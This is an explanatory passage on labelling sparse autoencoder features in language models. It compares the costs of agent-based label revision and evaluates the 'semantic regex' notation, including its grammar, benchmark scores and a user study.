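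An agent should also stop rewording a label when it has no new activations to explain. If two rounds of new experiments don't improve predictions, it can return to its best earlier label or start from a different idea. A low limit on rounds would probably suit most features, since DAFI used at most two rounds on 145 of 250 features and reached its limit of ten on only eight. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tested ten agent configurations on 20 interpretability tasks, similarly found that success depended on careful tests and informative counterexamples rather than the amount of exploration.

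### Which features justify the cost

The SPAR agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, so revising all 16,384 features in its SAE would cost about $6,400 to $27,900. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's loop cost only $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, compared with $0.0002 for a one-shot label, but GPT-4o mini had the weakest results of the explainers they tested.

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, SAGE used about 0.80 million tokens per feature and DAFI used 0.76 million, each at least twice as many as the longest SPAR runs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same DeepSeek model as DAFI, used 13.3 million tokens per feature without a budget limit. Its Input score was 94.0% on 25 features, less than three points above DAFI's score on the larger set of 100. The extra computing seems to have improved input accuracy only slightly.

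What matters for a budget is the cost of each label that revision corrects:

cost per corrected label = c / (p · q)

The average cost of correcting one label is *c*/(*pq*), where *c* is the cost of revising one feature, *p* is the share of chosen features whose labels are wrong, and *q* is the share of those that the agent fixes. In the hand audit, at most 16% of labels might lack a structural constraint. At that rate, if revising a feature costs $1 and the agent fixes half of the bad labels, each correction costs at least $12.50. If a cheap first test can select a group in which 60% of the labels are bad, the cost falls to about $3.30, plus the cost of the test.

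A good first test is to write ten passages that fit the label and ten near misses, run them through the model, and check the label against some natural activating passages. A label that passes probably doesn't need an agent to revise it. In DAFI's experiment, revision left the weaker half of the Input score unchanged for 64% of features.

Revising a label by experiment costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. This is worth spending on a feature that fails the first test if someone plans to rely on its label, for example to steer a model or to support a claim about how the model works. Features that look noisy are poor candidates, because an agent will probably spend its budget rewording a description of noise. Output features can also justify the cost, but only if the agent's target includes a test of what the feature makes the model write.

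## Writing structural constraints in a formal notation

Besides revising what a label claims about a feature, an explainer can write the label in a different language. An English label such as "the word 'stop', often in commands" doesn't make clear whether the feature requires a command or only tends to occur in one. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) proposed a small formal language in which each condition has a fixed place.

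### The grammar

Boggust and colleagues surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and added a component to the language when a pattern kept recurring. They stopped when the language could describe every feature they had examined. Three of the components match text:

- A symbol matches an exact string, which can be a phrase, a word or part of a word. `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
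- A lexeme matches the forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

The other components restrict or combine these:

- A context limits a match to a subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".
- A sequence puts parts side by side, and the text they match must be adjacent too.
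- A vertical bar separates alternatives.
- A question mark makes a part optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

The name "semantic regex" comes from regular expressions, which a program can check against text character by character. A program can't check a semantic regex that way, because a person or a language model has to judge from the meaning of "crimson" whether it belongs to the field "color".

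### Translating three labels

The exact label for the teaching example, "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", becomes:

`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

This expression requires "don't" to come directly before "stop", which the English label left open. Adding `[:symbol ever:]?` before the last part would also allow "don't ever stop". But many commands begin with a capital, as in "Don't stop", and the language doesn't specify whether a symbol matches both upper and lower case. The expression also covers the whole phrase without marking "stop" as the trigger. Ordinary regular expressions can do this with lookbehind. For example, `(?<=don't |won't )stop` matches only the word "stop", and only when "don't" or "won't" comes directly before it.

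The human label for "so far" in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison loses the same detail in translation. The translation, `[:symbol so far:]|[:symbol thus far:]|[:symbol to date:]`, covers all three phrases but omits the claim that the feature fires on the first word of each. Boggust and colleagues' scoring prompts similarly translate "The word 'guys' in the phrase 'you guys'" as `[:symbol you guys:]`, which doesn't single out "guys".

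The label "tokens ending in 'u'" can't be translated faithfully into the notation. `[:symbol u:]` doesn't restrict the letter to the end of the token, and `[:field tokens ending in u:]` puts a condition on spelling in a slot meant for meaning. The second workaround appears in the scoring prompts, where `[:symbol of:] [:field Capitalized Word:]` stands for "of" before a capitalised word. This is readable, but the condition is still an English phrase, so the brackets don't make it more precise.

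Grammatical role needs the same workaround, because the language has no component for subjects, objects or clauses. An explainer could write `[:field plural noun in object position:]`. The language also has no way to specify absolute position or to exclude anything, so it can't directly express "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'".

Distant dependencies are hard to write in the notation because the parts of a sequence must be adjacent and an optional part allows only the words it lists. Adding a symbol for "anywhere earlier in the text" wouldn't be enough by itself, because the explainer still receives windows of only 32 tokens.

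Negation can be easy or hard to write, depending on the feature. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes one feature in Gemma 3 4B that fires on negation markers in several languages, and another in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on tokens in negated contexts. `[:field negation markers:]` is a good label for the Gemma feature. The Llama feature would need something like `@{:context negated statement:}(...)`, but the notation has no symbol for "any token" to put in the parentheses. The context modifier also doesn't show where the negation's scope ends, so a reader might apply the label to every token in a passage that contains "not".

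### A notation that a program can check

An older method avoids the need for judgement by using only tokens. *N2G* (2023) builds a graph of the context that a neuron needs in order to fire on a particular token, so it keeps the trigger separate from the condition. Gao and colleagues used an improved version on SAE features. Starting from an activating passage, it works in three steps:

1. It finds the shortest ending of the passage that still activates the feature at half its original strength or more.
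2. It replaces tokens in that ending with padding. If the feature still fires, the position becomes a wildcard.
3. It inserts padding at the beginning to find out whether absolute position matters.

The word "stop" alone would not activate the "stop" feature, so the method would keep "don't stop". It finds the negation by experiment rather than relying on an explainer to identify it. The method can still miss a rarer alternative such as "won't stop", because Gao and colleagues built each graph from at most 16 random activations.

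A program can run the graph on new text and compute its precision and recall directly. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) reports that building graphs for every neuron in a model took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. The graphs worked well in the first two layers but generally got worse in deeper ones. Gao and colleagues found that the method captures only very simple patterns. One of their graphs had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. Semantic regexes can describe categories such as colours or politicians' titles, but their precision and recall can't be computed this directly.

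### Accuracy, length and consistency

Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the labels. It wrote each semantic regex from the feature's 10 strongest activating examples. For comparison, it also wrote prose labels with Neuronpedia's versions of two earlier methods. It used the 20 strongest examples for Paulo and colleagues' method and the 5 strongest for Bills and colleagues' method.

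The table gives average scores, first for semantic regexes and then for prose labels in the style of Paulo and colleagues. Clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness are the four FADE measures.

| Score | GPT-2 | Gemma 2, 16k features | Gemma 2, 65k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
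| Responsiveness | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.40 |

The paper concludes that semantic regexes perform on a par with prose, which seems generous. Its statistical test allowed them to be up to 5% worse. The paper reports that they met this standard in five of the 18 comparisons in the table: clarity for all three sets, detection for GPT-2, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma set. On purity they were 12 to 19 points behind. They did better against the prose labels in the style of Bills and colleagues, beating them on clarity in all three sets and on several other scores.

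Some of the shortfall may come from the scorer, which had to learn the language from a short description. Boggust and colleagues observed models misinterpreting the language's components, both when writing labels and when scoring them. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o in both roles left the purity gap almost unchanged on 520 GPT-2 features (0.74 against 0.86), but both models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

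The prompts contain errors that could add to the confusion. The clarity-test prompt includes an example with a "topic" component, which the language doesn't have. In the detection prompt, three of the five sample passages for the "you guys" label contain that phrase, yet the sample answer rejects all five. That answer would be right for fuzzing, where the prompt marks the wrong tokens. The mistake affects prose labels too, so it doesn't favour either format, but it is a bad example for a scorer that has to apply a condition on wording.

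Even equal scores wouldn't show that semantic regexes capture structural constraints more often. The silent passages were random, so `[:symbol stop:]` would have scored as well as the full expression. Clarity is the most relevant of these scores because it is lower for labels that are too broad. The two formats were within two points on clarity. If the notation had led explainers to include many more of the required conditions, clarity should have risen, unless the model's trouble with the notation cancelled the gain.

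The explainer's instructions may be part of the problem. The steps are to look for a pattern inside the delimiters, describe it precisely with as few components as possible, and then check whether the examples share a topic. With the "stop" feature, the delimiters enclose only "stop", and negation isn't a topic. An explainer that followed these steps literally would write `[:symbol stop:]`. One worked example does include neighbouring words, for a feature that fires on "the" between a multiplier and an amount, but the instructions don't include a step for checking the words next to the trigger. Adding one would be an easy experiment.

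Semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for prose labels in the style of Paulo and colleagues and 55 for those in the style of Bills and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from leaving out unnecessary detail. One prose label described the sequence 54 as "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the semantic regex was just `[:symbol 54:]`. The notation isn't inherently more compact, since `[:symbol on:]` and "the word 'on'" both take 13 characters.

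Semantic regexes were also more consistent than prose labels. For each of five features per layer of GPT-2, the explainer wrote five labels from different random samples of activating examples. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the shorter prose labels and 0% for the longer ones. This consistency could help researchers find duplicate features. For example, two Gemma features that fire on "Advertisement" got the same semantic regex but different prose labels. However, short labels are more likely to match by chance, and identical labels can share the same omission, as with DECODE's agreement score.

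Boggust and colleagues also compared layers by counting the parts of each label. In a sample of 1,000 features per layer, labels for features in later layers had more components and used more fields. This trend fits other evidence that later layers represent more complex patterns, but the count includes only the conditions the explainer wrote down. If explainers omit more conditions in later layers, the real increase is larger than the measured one.

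### Can readers predict where a feature stops firing?

Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the labels to predict what does and does not activate a feature. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features. Each expert read semantic regexes for three features and prose labels for three others, then wrote three phrases that should activate each feature and one near miss that should not.

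For each set of phrases, the researchers subtracted the activation of the near miss from the highest activation among the three intended matches. By this measure, participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on nine of the 12 features. If the formats were equally good and ties were impossible, semantic regexes would still win on at least nine features about 7% of the time. Counting ties as wins makes the evidence even weaker. Each feature's average for each format also comes from only about six people.

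The score is less informative than the individual answers. Someone whose three phrases produced activations of 12, 0 and 0 would get the same score as someone whose phrases all produced 12. The score also doesn't account for how close the near miss is, so an unrelated phrase could get full credit because it doesn't activate the feature.

One feature fires on variants of "expected to". Its prose label included the claim that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction". A participant took this as a requirement and offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of the phrase "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, contained no such claim. In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues show a much better near miss from someone who read the regex, "She's expecting in November", which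 keeps the verb but drops "to".

Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Every participant who read `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases. The prose label contained "hours in the 'p.m.' format", but one reader took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". Both labels included the structural constraint, so the error came from the reader. This is the best evidence for the notation, since it suggests that people are less likely to overlook a condition that has its own brackets.

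A prose label worked better than a semantic regex for a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences. After reading the regex `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led them to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly. Boggust and colleagues call the semantic regex accurate but too minimal. One could equally say that it omits a constraint, because the feature needs a surrounding sentence to fire strongly. The prose label didn't state that constraint either, but its extra words happened to lead participants to write text that came closer to meeting it.

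The researchers used only features for which both labels had detection scores above 75%, and then checked by hand that both were accurate. The results therefore show how well people understand labels that are already good, but they can't show which format makes explainers include more constraints.

### Terse, variable and tangled labels

Short labels are easier to read but can be misleading. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would also expect the feature to fire on "guitarist". Boggust and colleagues suggest adding subcategories, such as `[:field musician.name:]`, or having a model test and correct its labels. Testing and correcting labels would address omitted conditions more directly, because adding syntax doesn't help if the explainer hasn't found the condition.

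Several expressions can also describe the same pattern. An explainer might write `[:symbol German:]` or `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])`, though the added context contributes almost nothing. It might list both "fruit" and "Fruit" for one feature and only "fruit" for another, so a reader can't tell whether the features really differ. A capitalization rule would fix that inconsistency, and a style guide could reduce others.

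Features with many meanings are harder to describe in this notation. Alternatives work when there are only a few meanings, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. For features with more, the explainer produced long lists of unrelated words and punctuation marks under a vague context such as "syntax". Such a list might match the ten examples it came from and still predict little about new text. But readers can tell from it that the explainer found no single pattern, which is harder to see from a fluent English label such as "function words in narrative text".
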